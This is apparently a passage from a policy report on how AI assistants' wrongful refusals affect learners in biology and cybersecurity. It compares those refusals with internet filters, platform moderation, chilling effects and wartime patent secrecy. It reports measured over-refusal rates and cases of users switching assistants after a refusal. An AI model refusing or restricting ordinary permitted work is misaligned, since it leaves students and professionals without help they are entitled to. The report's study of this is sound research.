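Most people still get much of their information from sources other than chatbots. In a February survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, about half used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Most of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 34 per cent of people in six countries used generative AI weekly and 24 per cent used it weekly to find information, though each figure had roughly doubled in a year. Even fewer people use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent consulted them weekly for news and only 1 per cent called them their main source.

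Young people and learners make up much of the assistants' user base. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages, and about 10 per cent of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, that is about 260 million such messages a day. The message samples excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, so they miss most school pupils, but Gottfried and colleagues note that American teenagers also use chatbots mainly to look things up.

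A few products dominate this market. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini took nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. But ChatGPT's lead is shrinking. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* puts its share of users worldwide at 46.4 per cent at the end of May, compared with 27.7 per cent for Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Claude.

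Use of older sources of information is falling at very different rates. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that people viewed about 8 per cent fewer Wikipedia pages in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, a fall that the Wikimedia Foundation blames on AI. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of new questions fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

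AI can't explain the whole collapse in new questions on Stack Overflow. The yearly total had already fallen by 39 per cent between 2016 and 2022, and many people found the site's moderators hostile. But ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, and by 2025 the total had fallen by another 92 per cent. The site still holds about 24 million old questions, which people may go on reading.

AI also changes what people see when they use a search engine. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries above their search results. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which such summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8 per cent when they appeared.

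Most information therefore does not reach the public through a few assistants, though answers to programmers' everyday questions may come close. If current trends continue, a few assistants will become the main source on more subjects.

### Who has a second assistant?

A person who uses two assistants can get around a refusal more easily than a person who uses one. Estimates of how many people use more than one vary widely. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, estimates that about 20 per cent of AI users have at least two apps. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4 per cent of 170 users had used two or more assistants in the past six months, but those users came mainly from online technology communities.

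According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent use Gemini, and about 50 per cent use any chatbot. About 6 per cent therefore use chatbots but not ChatGPT, so at least 18 of the 24 per cent who use Gemini must also use ChatGPT. That is about a third of all chatbot users, although some may rarely open one of the two.

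Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each assistant independently refuses 20 per cent of harmless requests. If a fifth of users have a second assistant, 16.8 per cent of requests still go unanswered. If 82.4 per cent do, 6.8 per cent go unanswered. Variety among assistants helps little when most people use only one, although anyone can open another, often for free.

Which assistants people use also matters. The table compares Pew's figures with the share of harmless biology questions that each company's models refused when Marshall and colleagues tested them in May.

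| Assistant | Used by US adults | Used by ages 18 to 29 | Harmless biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | about 2% or less |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | about 2% or less |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 2 to 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 21 to 24% |

Claude, the strictest of the four assistants, has the fewest users. Its newer model, Opus 5.5, refused even more of these questions in the autumn, but Anthropic's app can pass them to Opus 5, which may well answer. Beginners mostly ask the kind of questions tested here, so an ordinary biology student who uses ChatGPT or Gemini should get few wrongful refusals, at least at first.

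### Why a refusal stops a learner sooner

If an assistant refuses to answer an expert such as a virologist, the expert can word the question more precisely, look in the right journal, ask a colleague or apply for vetted access. A first-year student may not know the technical terms or the journals, probably has no expert colleague to ask, and has no credentials to support an application.

Suppose that rewording the question, trying another assistant, checking a textbook and asking a colleague each have an independent, even chance of producing the answer. An expert who can do all four is left without an answer after about 6 per cent of refusals, compared with 50 per cent for a learner who only thinks of rewording. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same refusal rate can do far more harm to beginners.

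A learner may also misunderstand a refusal. An expert who reads "I can't help with that" usually knows that the answer exists and that the company has chosen to withhold it, but a beginner might conclude that nobody knows the answer, that the question was foolish or that the subject is illegal. The assistant's explanation may not help, since its stated reason for refusing can be wrong. Beginners find it even harder to recognise a vague answer as restricted, because they don't know what an expert would have added.

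A student who asks in everyday language how a virus spreads is less likely to trigger a safety classifier than a researcher who names the strain and the laboratory method. Students lose this advantage as they learn the subject and start using its technical terms.

### From curiosity to a profession

In microbiology, the restrictions mostly affect students once they begin research. A curious teenager or an undergraduate revising for an exam can get ChatGPT to explain how viruses reproduce. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that OpenAI's filter blocks many routine research tasks, so a student who moves from reading about viruses to analysing data on them may find ChatGPT much less helpful.

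By that stage, most microbiology students have a supervisor and a laboratory, which they need anyway because nobody learns to grow cells from text alone. If an AI assistant refuses a question, the supervisor can answer it or suggest another tool, so a refusal is unlikely to drive a committed student out of science.

Refusals might affect which field a student picks. If an assistant helps with a trial project on cancer but keeps refusing to help with one on infectious disease, cancer research will look easier. The student still becomes a biologist, so the loss to infectious disease research would not show up in the number of biology graduates. None of the refusal tests followed students long enough to find out whether this happens.

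Restrictions reach beginners earlier in cybersecurity, because students learn to defend systems partly by attacking practice systems that teachers or contest organisers set up. A request for help with a practice target can look exactly like a request for help with a real break-in, so the wrongful refusals that CyberDualEval and Campbell and colleagues measured matter for training as well as professional work.

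People can also teach themselves computer security with just a laptop, which makes the field accessible to those who can't afford a degree. These learners have nobody to ask when an assistant refuses, and they may need a security job before they can get vetted access to an assistant that would help them learn the skills for that job. But people drawn to computer security are probably better than most at finding and running a permissive open-weight model.

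### What people do after a refusal

When an assistant refuses a learner's question, the learner can give up, reword it, switch to another assistant or search elsewhere. Researchers have studied how people feel about refusals more closely than which of these options they choose.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 general questions with answers from an AI system, some correct and some false. In four of the five groups, people also saw either two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Everyone rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

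Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.91 for participants who saw two refusals, but only to 1.41 for those who saw four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The refusals did not make participants think the system's other answers were more accurate.

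A low score is unsurprising when people are rating their satisfaction with an answer they did not get. The reasons given for not answering were also missing or conflicting information, not a safety policy. Participants could only rate the responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have tried again. It does suggest a risk that a student who moves to a less careful model will feel better served even if its answer is wrong.

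Some people do keep trying, as many did in RAND's hacking trial. But those participants had a set task, whereas a student with an idle question can drop it. A student who worries about attracting suspicion might not ask at all. Researchers have also looked for this effect in search engine use.

There is some evidence of users switching between assistants. Awan and colleagues asked users what frustrated them most about AI assistants. The most common answers were fabricated information (22.4 per cent of responses) and "censorship", including unnecessary refusals (15.3 per cent). The 26 Grok users who rated their reasons for choosing it gave its content policy the highest score.

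Grok's reputation for refusing less is misleading in biology. Grok 4.20 refused more of the risky questions in BioTIER's July test than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a student who switched from ChatGPT to Grok to avoid refusals could have gotten more of them. Few learners will read a refusal test, so most have to choose an assistant by reputation or by trial and error.

### Does knowledge collapse apply to refusals?

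Peterson's 2024 model of "knowledge collapse" describes how reliance on AI could shrink public knowledge even if assistants never refused a request. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes him defining this collapse as a "progressive narrowing" of "the set of information available to humans".

*Doom Researching* (2026) describes the process as a loop. Language models tend to produce the most typical ideas in their training data. People who rely on the models mostly meet those ideas and repeat them in their own writing. Developers train later models on that writing, and the range of ideas narrows again. This happens only if people find AI easier to use than a library or other sources and don't consult those sources to make up for what AI leaves out.

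A simple calculation, using invented numbers rather than Peterson's, shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose 10 per cent of the writing on a subject covers its lesser-known parts, and AI gives those parts half the space they had in its training material. Suppose also that half of all new writing relies on AI. If the other half relies on the latest writing by other people, the share about lesser-known parts falls by a quarter each round, to 2.4 per cent after five rounds. If the other half goes back to the original sources, the share settles at about 6.7 per cent instead of continuing to fall towards zero.

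A simulation by Collins and colleagues has a similar result. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy* (2026), it extends Rogers' paradox, an older result in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because people copy knowledge that is out of date. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI system that learned from the population's average, but it disappeared when people could learn for themselves after copying failed. The simulation is related to Peterson's model but doesn't test it directly.

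Evidence from real writing supports part of the argument. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies in which writing styles became less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. People can write in similar styles and still know different things, so this is weak evidence that knowledge is shrinking. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that human authors can also spread the narrowing. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them spreads the model's list, and AI-text detectors would not flag the article. Writers who rely on Google's top results do something similar, but AI makes it much easier.

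*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related model, in which people put less effort into learning because AI does the work for them. It accepts that the danger is real but finds the predicted collapse far from certain. That prediction depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody measured for the model, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend.

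All of this work concerns answers that leave things out, and the reader usually can't tell. With a refusal, the reader at least knows that something is missing. A refusal resembles a failed attempt to copy in the simulation by Collins and colleagues, where people did better if they learned for themselves after copying failed.

In the invented example, the AI might instead refuse every question about the lesser-known parts, while half of all writers still use the original sources. If the people it refuses drop the subject, the share of writing about those parts falls to 5 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent with narrowed answers. If half of them turn to the original sources, the share is 7.5 per cent. On these numbers, a refusal preserves more knowledge than a narrowed answer if it sends more than one refused person in three to the original sources. There is little evidence on what people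 do after a refusal.

Peterson's model applies best to restrictions that users can't see. If an assistant gives a vague answer about a laboratory method and doesn't say that it has left anything out, the student has no reason to look further. Even then, companies restrict only a few fields, so any narrowing their policies cause should be mostly limited to those fields.

### What learners gain

Restricted assistants may still leave learners much better off than they were before assistants existed. A student can ask ChatGPT at any hour to explain an idea again and again, in simpler words each time. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries, where some students have never had a specialist to ask. In Pew's survey, about three in ten American adults said chatbots helped keep them informed, while 5 per cent said chatbots made them less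 informed.

Research on misuse also provides evidence of these benefits. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did far better on biology tasks with AI than with the internet alone. That is worrying when a novice wants to build a weapon, but the same help could benefit someone who wants to become a biologist. However, the novices were tested while using AI, and a student who gets the right answer that way may not have learned how to find it.

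Textbooks, teachers and videos remain available too. Even the participants with unrestricted AI in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found YouTube more helpful than the AI. A refusal to explain a standard technique does little harm to students who know of a good video on it.

Whether the restrictions look harmful depends partly on whether they are compared with having no AI or with having an unrestricted assistant. Suppose there are four steps from a first interest in a subject to an established career, and an unrestricted assistant would raise the share of people who complete each step by 10 per cent. About 46 per cent more people would then reach the end than without AI. If refusals cancelled the benefit at the last two steps, the increase would be 21 per cent. Learners would still be better off than before AI, but the profession would gain 17 per cent fewer new members than with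 an unrestricted assistant. The real effects might be smaller, since jobs and laboratory places are limited.

The comparison with life before AI also holds only if the older sources last. Textbooks probably will, but a student with an unusual question often needs a person to answer it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*, the researcher Sharma explains that sites like Stack Overflow get most of their traffic from routine questions, and that those questions are moving to AI. If the experts leave too, programmers whose security questions are refused by an assistant will have fewer people to ask than they would have had in 2014.

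## What do search filters and platform moderation show?

Libraries, search engines and video sites limited what people could look up long before AI assistants existed. Researchers have studied these restrictions for more than twenty years and have measured some effects that nobody has yet measured for assistants, such as where people go after a ban.

### What a stricter filter adds

In 2000 the US Congress passed a law requiring schools and libraries to install pornography filters if they wanted certain federal funds. Critics feared that the filters would also keep teenagers from information on subjects such as contraception and HIV. In 2002 Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested this in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated a teenager's searches, 24 on health and 6 for pornography. Of the 3,987 results, 2,467 were health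 sites, 516 were pornographic and the rest were neither. Then they tried seven blocking products, each at two or three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% |

Among the sites in the study, moving from the least strict filter setting to the moderate one would block about 15 more pornographic sites and 90 more health sites. Moving from the moderate setting to the strictest would block only about 5 more pornographic sites, but roughly 470 more health sites.

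Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reports that a spokesman for the filter maker N2H2 thought the study had "laid to rest" the worry about filters blocking health sites, while free-speech advocates thought it showed how clumsy filters were. Both views had some merit, because schools and libraries chose their own settings. At the least strict setting, the share of health sites blocked differed by less than two percentage points across the seven products, so the choice of setting mattered much more than the choice of product.

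The low average at that setting also masked heavier blocking on some topics. For some searches on sexual health and homosexuality, the filters blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites. A teenager with a question about condoms would probably have been more likely to notice the filter than one reading about diabetes. The effects of Fable 5's classifiers could be similarly concentrated, even though Anthropic reports that more than 95 per cent of sessions are unaffected.

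Extra strictness has also achieved little in some assistants. In RefusalBench, nearly all the extra requests that Claude Opus 4.7 refused, compared with Opus 4.6, were harmless. But stricter filter settings had little more pornography to catch, because even the loosest setting caught 87 per cent of it. GPT-5.5 refused only about half of the risky biology questions in SecureBio's July test, so OpenAI could still gain a good deal by tightening its restrictions. The filter study is a better guide for a company whose assistant already refuses nearly everything dangerous.

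In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law for libraries, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. That takes a minute and requires no credentials, though some people would be embarrassed to ask. The nearest equivalent for assistants is verified access, which takes longer and excludes many legitimate users.

### Hacking lessons on YouTube

On 2 July 2019 YouTube added "instructional hacking and phishing" to its examples of harmful content, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube no longer allows ‘instructional hacking and phishing’ videos* (2019). The new entry covered videos that showed people how to bypass computer security or steal passwords and personal data. Its wording did not distinguish between thieves and professional security testers, who bypass security as part of their job.

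The same week, Kody Kinzie, who makes a computer security series for beginners, could not upload his next episode, a Fourth of July video showing how to launch fireworks over Wi-Fi. Tubefilter's *After Wrath Of “Angry Computer Nerds,” YouTube Reverses Strike On Ethical Hacking* (2019) explains that YouTube had barred the channel from uploading for a week as a penalty for an earlier video on weaknesses in Wi-Fi.

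Within days YouTube withdrew the penalty and called it a mistake. It said the rule was not new, and its policies already made an exception for educational videos. The reviewer, whether human or automated, had apparently applied the ban and missed the exception. A security blogger quoted in ITPro's *White hat gets firework hack restored on YouTube* argued that the ban would weaken defence because people can't stop an attack they don't understand. Most people can recognise a burglar climbing through a window, the blogger said, but few could recognise someone breaking into a website.

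YouTube has since narrowed the wording of its *Harmful or dangerous content policy*, which now bans demonstrations of hacking "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm". A first violation usually brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a short training course and doesn't break the same rule again.

Mistakes have still happened under rules of this kind. The Daily Swig reports that YouTube removed the channel of Katie Paxton-Fear, a British university lecturer who teaches people to find software flaws, without the usual warnings. It restored the channel the same day, after she appealed. In 2025 YouTube took down tutorials on installing Windows 11 without a Microsoft account or on unsupported computers. YouTube said the videos encouraged activities that risked "serious physical harm or death", according to Tom's Hardware's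 *Windows 11 videos demonstrating account and hardware requirements bypass purged from YouTube*. Low End Mac's *YouTube Restores CyberCPU Tech's Videos, But Not for Greg Hrutkay or Britec09* (2025) criticizes YouTube for restoring one creator's videos while two others who had posted much the same thing were still waiting.

TikTok made similar mistakes. Cox found in *TikTok Is Removing Educational Hacking Videos* that the platform had removed videos by several security teachers, one of whom warned that creators would get fed up and leave. The two companies could make this mistake without a common rule because a lesson on hacking looks much like an incitement to hack on any platform. Different assistants may wrongly refuse the same security questions for the same reason.

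These cases don't show how often platforms remove legitimate lessons, because removals make the news mainly when the creator has a following. Kinzie thanked "hundreds of angry computer nerds" for getting his video back. When an assistant refuses a student, the student has no such group to complain on their behalf, and probably doesn't know whether anyone else got the same refusal.

### One database for many platforms

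Platforms also share their judgements directly. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies it. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known child abuse images, and a platform can check every upload against them. Facebook adopted the system in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016.

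*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes PhotoDNA, which detects known child sexual abuse images, as widely seen as a success. Companies have little to argue about because almost everyone agrees on what these images are and that they are harmful in every context. Even so, one error could affect many people. In 2008, a British organisation that maintains a list of such material mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain were temporarily unable to edit any Wikipedia page.

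Terrorist content is much harder to define, because journalists, researchers and opponents of terrorism share the same images as its supporters. Social media companies hesitated to build a similar database for it, but changed their minds in 2016 after European legislators threatened to regulate them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry organisation founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, now runs the database.

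At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 it expanded to include attackers' footage of their own violence, and after 2021 to include their manifestos and branded propaganda. GIFCT (2025) reports that it held about 408,000 distinct items by the end of 2024. Among hashes labelled by type of behaviour, 76 per cent concerned the glorification of terrorist acts, a category that Douek calls notoriously vague. Only 5 per cent concerned recruitment and instruction, the category closest to AI companies' concerns.

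Each member decides what to do when an upload matches a hash, so adding a hash doesn't automatically remove anything. Members can record that they disagree with an entry, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback. In *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch expects small companies to remove every match automatically because they don't have the staff to check.

If they do, a shared list can be worse than having every platform copy one company's decisions. Suppose 24 platforms, about the number that GIFCT lists as connected or connecting, share a database and remove whatever is on it. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly adding a particular news video, the chance that the video disappears from every platform is 21 per cent, because any one of them can add it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this veto problem. If an entry took effect only after a second platform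 had independently chosen to add it, the chance would fall to 2.4 per cent. AI companies that pooled lists of forbidden requests would face the same problem and could reduce it in the same way.

### Content cartels

Douek calls arrangements like GIFCT's "content cartels", in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. Someone whose post disappears can't easily find out which company made the original judgement. The largest companies also end up setting the rules for small ones, and the public may mistake a single decision for a consensus.

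Platforms can end up restricting the same material without a formal agreement. When Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's material from iTunes, other platforms quickly followed. Mark Zuckerberg made Facebook's decision after hearing what Apple had done. Several companies reached the same conclusion, but their judgements were hardly independent.

Shared standards also reproduce the gaps in official lists. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* describes industry norms as relying heavily on such lists and on the largest platforms' rules. Douek gives the example of Facebook and Twitter, which removed Islamic State supporters more readily than American white supremacists because the US government kept no equivalent list of the latter. An assistant whose restrictions followed the select agent list could similarly be strict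 about the organisms on it and lax about others.

Douek accepts some cooperation, and JustPaste.it shows why. This text-sharing site, run by one young man in Poland, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He had trouble moderating posts in Arabic and could have removed them all. Joining GIFCT let him look for known propaganda instead. A small AI company without biologists might likewise block all of virology unless it could borrow a better classifier from a larger company.

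Douek suggests that companies should cooperate when material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when small platforms can't build the detection tools themselves. For lawful material that people reasonably disagree about, each company should make and defend its own rules. For cases in between, whether to cooperate depends on evidence about harm and accuracy. Any shared system should have outside oversight, and a successful appeal on one platform should correct the mistake on all of them.

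AI companies have begun to join these arrangements. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names Anthropic, TikTok and GitHub among a record seven new members. Membership doesn't mean that Claude's refusals draw on the database. The database would be of limited use for text anyway, because hashes match copies of existing files and an assistant writes a new answer each time. To coordinate refusals, the companies would have to share rules or classifiers, and a mistake in one could block a whole class of questions.

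### The missing Syrian videos

People in Syria uploaded enormous amounts of war footage, much of it to YouTube. In 2017 YouTube introduced software to find and delete violent and extremist videos, and the software also deleted evidence of war crimes. These losses show how badly software can judge a video when its value depends on who filmed it and why. They came from YouTube's own system, so they aren't evidence that the shared database caused any losses.

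The Syrian Archive keeps copies of such footage and checks each month whether the originals are still online. In early 2020 the share of this material missing from YouTube rose from 13 to 20 per cent, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. By March 2021 almost a quarter was gone, even though the group had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to Rudaw's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that 619, or 11 per cent, had disappeared.

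Some of the losses are permanent. In 2017, YouTube deleted the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a young citizen-journalist. Islamic State had executed him three years earlier for his reporting, so he could not appeal, and the channel could not be restored.

Appeals catch only some mistakes, even when the person affected is alive to appeal. The table below shows rounded Facebook figures for the first three months of 2020, as reported by Human Rights Watch.

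| Kind of post | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored without appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,000 | 23,000 | 199,000 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 480,000 | 120,000 | 1,500 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million | 64,000 | 1,100 |
| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 233,000 | 57,000 | 11,000 |

Users appealed about 3 per cent of Facebook's removals for terrorist propaganda. Facebook restored nearly nine times as many of these posts without an appeal as after one, perhaps because it found a fault that had affected a large batch. For the other three categories, it restored very little without an appeal. Having few complaints is therefore poor evidence that a filter works well, and a company that wants to know its error rate has to check a sample of its own decisions.

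### A disputed claim about COVID-19

Moderators can also correctly apply a rule that is wrong. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. In May, 18 scientists argued in a letter to the journal *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural origin both remained possible. On 26 May, President Biden said he had told US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin further. Facebook stopped removing the claim the same day, citing the continuing investigations.

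Facebook had treated an open question as settled, though its reversal didn't mean that the claim was true. The rule also covered only part of the dispute, because a natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory. Posts about an engineered virus and posts about a laboratory escape used much of the same vocabulary, so a moderator in a hurry could easily have confused them.

An appeal would not have helped someone whose post actually broke the rule. The correction depended on scientists and journalists who could keep discussing the question in places where Facebook's rule didn't apply. Other platforms relied on the same health authorities, so they could make the same mistake without copying one another. AI companies that share testers could likewise all misjudge a topic. Outsiders would then need somewhere else to investigate it, and such places become harder to find as people rely more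 on assistants.

The comparison fits factual disputes better than laboratory methods. Facebook removed an opinion about what had happened, and new evidence could show that the rule was a mistake. When an assistant refuses to explain how to alter a virus, its developer usually accepts that the information is correct. The developer may misjudge how dangerous the answer is, but a public investigation is unlikely to settle that.

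### Questions people stop asking

Restrictions can also discourage people from asking at all. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance of the internet, and researchers used the sudden publicity to test whether people then avoided sensitive topics.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined the popularity of 282 Google search terms in 11 countries, which independent raters had scored for sensitivity. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance, people searched less for terms that the raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Their total monthly views fell from about 3 million just before the disclosures to about 2.2 million two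 months later.

Surveillance may not explain all of that drop. Views had been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism temporarily. Fighting in Gaza similarly caused a sharp rise in views of the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. Google's data have a different weakness because they show a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches. Some people may also have moved to a search engine that promised more privacy and made the same searches there. The two studies are more convincing together than separately because they used different data and found a change in the same direction.

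Neither study is about refusals, but AI companies monitor conversations too, and a conversation can reveal much more about a person's plans than a few search terms. Suppose 100 students have a harmless question about a toxin. Ten decide not to ask because they don't want to look suspicious, and the assistant refuses 5 of the other 90. The company would record a refusal rate of under 6 per cent, although 15 of the 100 students got no answer from the assistant.

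Deterrence might also prevent some misuse. A person with a half-formed idea of poisoning someone might drop it after learning that the company reads flagged conversations. The surveillance studies can't separate such people from curious people, who are probably far more numerous.

### Do bans and removals work?

Reddit provides the best evidence that a platform's restrictions can work. In 2015 it banned several communities for harassment, including a large one devoted to mocking fat people and another devoted to racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the members did next. More of them than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent, and the communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

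That study covered only Reddit, so it could not show what the people who left did elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities to the websites their members set up after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both became less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers, but signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters. The restrictions shrank that group and may have left a more extreme core.

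Committed users will also move more than once. Douek describes how Islamic State accounts moved from the messaging app Telegram to a service called Riot and, when Riot removed them too, to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. The accounts probably lost some followers with each move, but the people most determined to communicate found another place to do so, and the organisers needed only one permissive or poorly staffed service.

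Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation was much less successful than Reddit's bans. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook removed anti-vaccine material, but overall engagement with such material did not fall (*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic*). The anti-vaccine content that remained became more misleading and more politically polarised. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content.

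The design of the two sites may explain some of the difference. Reddit closed whole communities, so their members had to rebuild them elsewhere. Facebook removed pages and posts from a network of linked groups, and people could still find the material through the remaining groups. Refusing one request is more like Facebook's approach, because the user keeps the account and can try again. Closing the account is more like Reddit's, though a banned user may soon return, as Anthropic found.

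### How far the comparison goes

Reddit's bans worked partly because the banned communities depended on having many members. A hateful forum that loses most of its audience does less harm, even if its keenest members carry on elsewhere. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, no matter how many less determined people give up. The Reddit studies are therefore much stronger evidence for using restrictions against casual misuse than against a patient attacker.

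When a platform removes a video, the person who posted it knows exactly what was removed, has a reason to appeal and can often tell followers about it. Someone whose question an assistant refuses may never find out what the answer would have been, and has less reason to appeal because rewording the question or trying another assistant is usually quicker. Each wrongly refused user may therefore lose little, but the company hears about few of its mistakes.

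A filter or a search engine hides a page that still exists, so a teenager whose school blocks a health site can read it at home. When an assistant refuses, it withholds an explanation that it would have written for one user. This loss is harder to document, because there is no deleted original for a group like the Syrian Archive to save. It can also be easier to repair, because another model may be able to write an equally good explanation of cell biology, while nobody can replace deleted footage of a 2014 air strike by filming it again.

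SecureBio and AI Watchman run repeated refusal tests similar to the Syrian Archive's monthly checks, but these tests cover only the questions their designers thought to include. The companies have records of the questions from real users that their assistants refused. An outside auditor given a random sample of those questions could estimate how many of the refusals were mistakes.

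## What did earlier controls on dangerous knowledge do to science?

Governments restricted what scientists could publish and handle long before AI assistants existed. Researchers have compared the work affected by a few of these controls with similar work outside the rules. Nobody has yet managed such a comparison for AI refusals.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, on roughly one application in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the programme's sudden end to measure its effect on later invention.

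Officials could impose secrecy on a patent application much more easily than they could lift it. Four agencies reviewed the applications that patent examiners flagged, and the patent office issued a secrecy order if any one of them asked for it. All four had to agree to lift an order early. This is the veto problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described. Anyone who disobeyed an order faced up to two years in prison, and inventors had no right of appeal. One agency's records cover 4,837 orders and list only 311 as withdrawn early.

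On 30 November 1945 the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and looked at how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. As a further check, he included about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open.

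The effect depended on who owned the patent. If a secret patent's owner did not work for the government's wartime research office, later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite it if it dated from 1945 than from 1940, after allowing for the trend among ordinary patents. Patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy was probably the cause. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions three or four years later, then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for some years without suppressing the ideas permanently.

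Gross found no such loss for the research office's contractors. This may be because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, or because, unlike other firms, they had the government as a customer.

Firms with a large share of secret patent applications in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

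The orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books from 1945 onwards. But ordinary military classification was also easing at that time, so the orders can't explain the whole increase. Books are also poor evidence of what other governments knew. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the atomic bomb while its patents were still secret.

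An AI refusal is much milder than a secrecy order, because the scientist can still publish, read the literature and sell the result. Gross's 15 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of refusals. His finding about contractors is more useful, since it suggests that a restriction does less damage when the people most likely to build on the work can get permission to see it.

### Dangerous microbes after 2001

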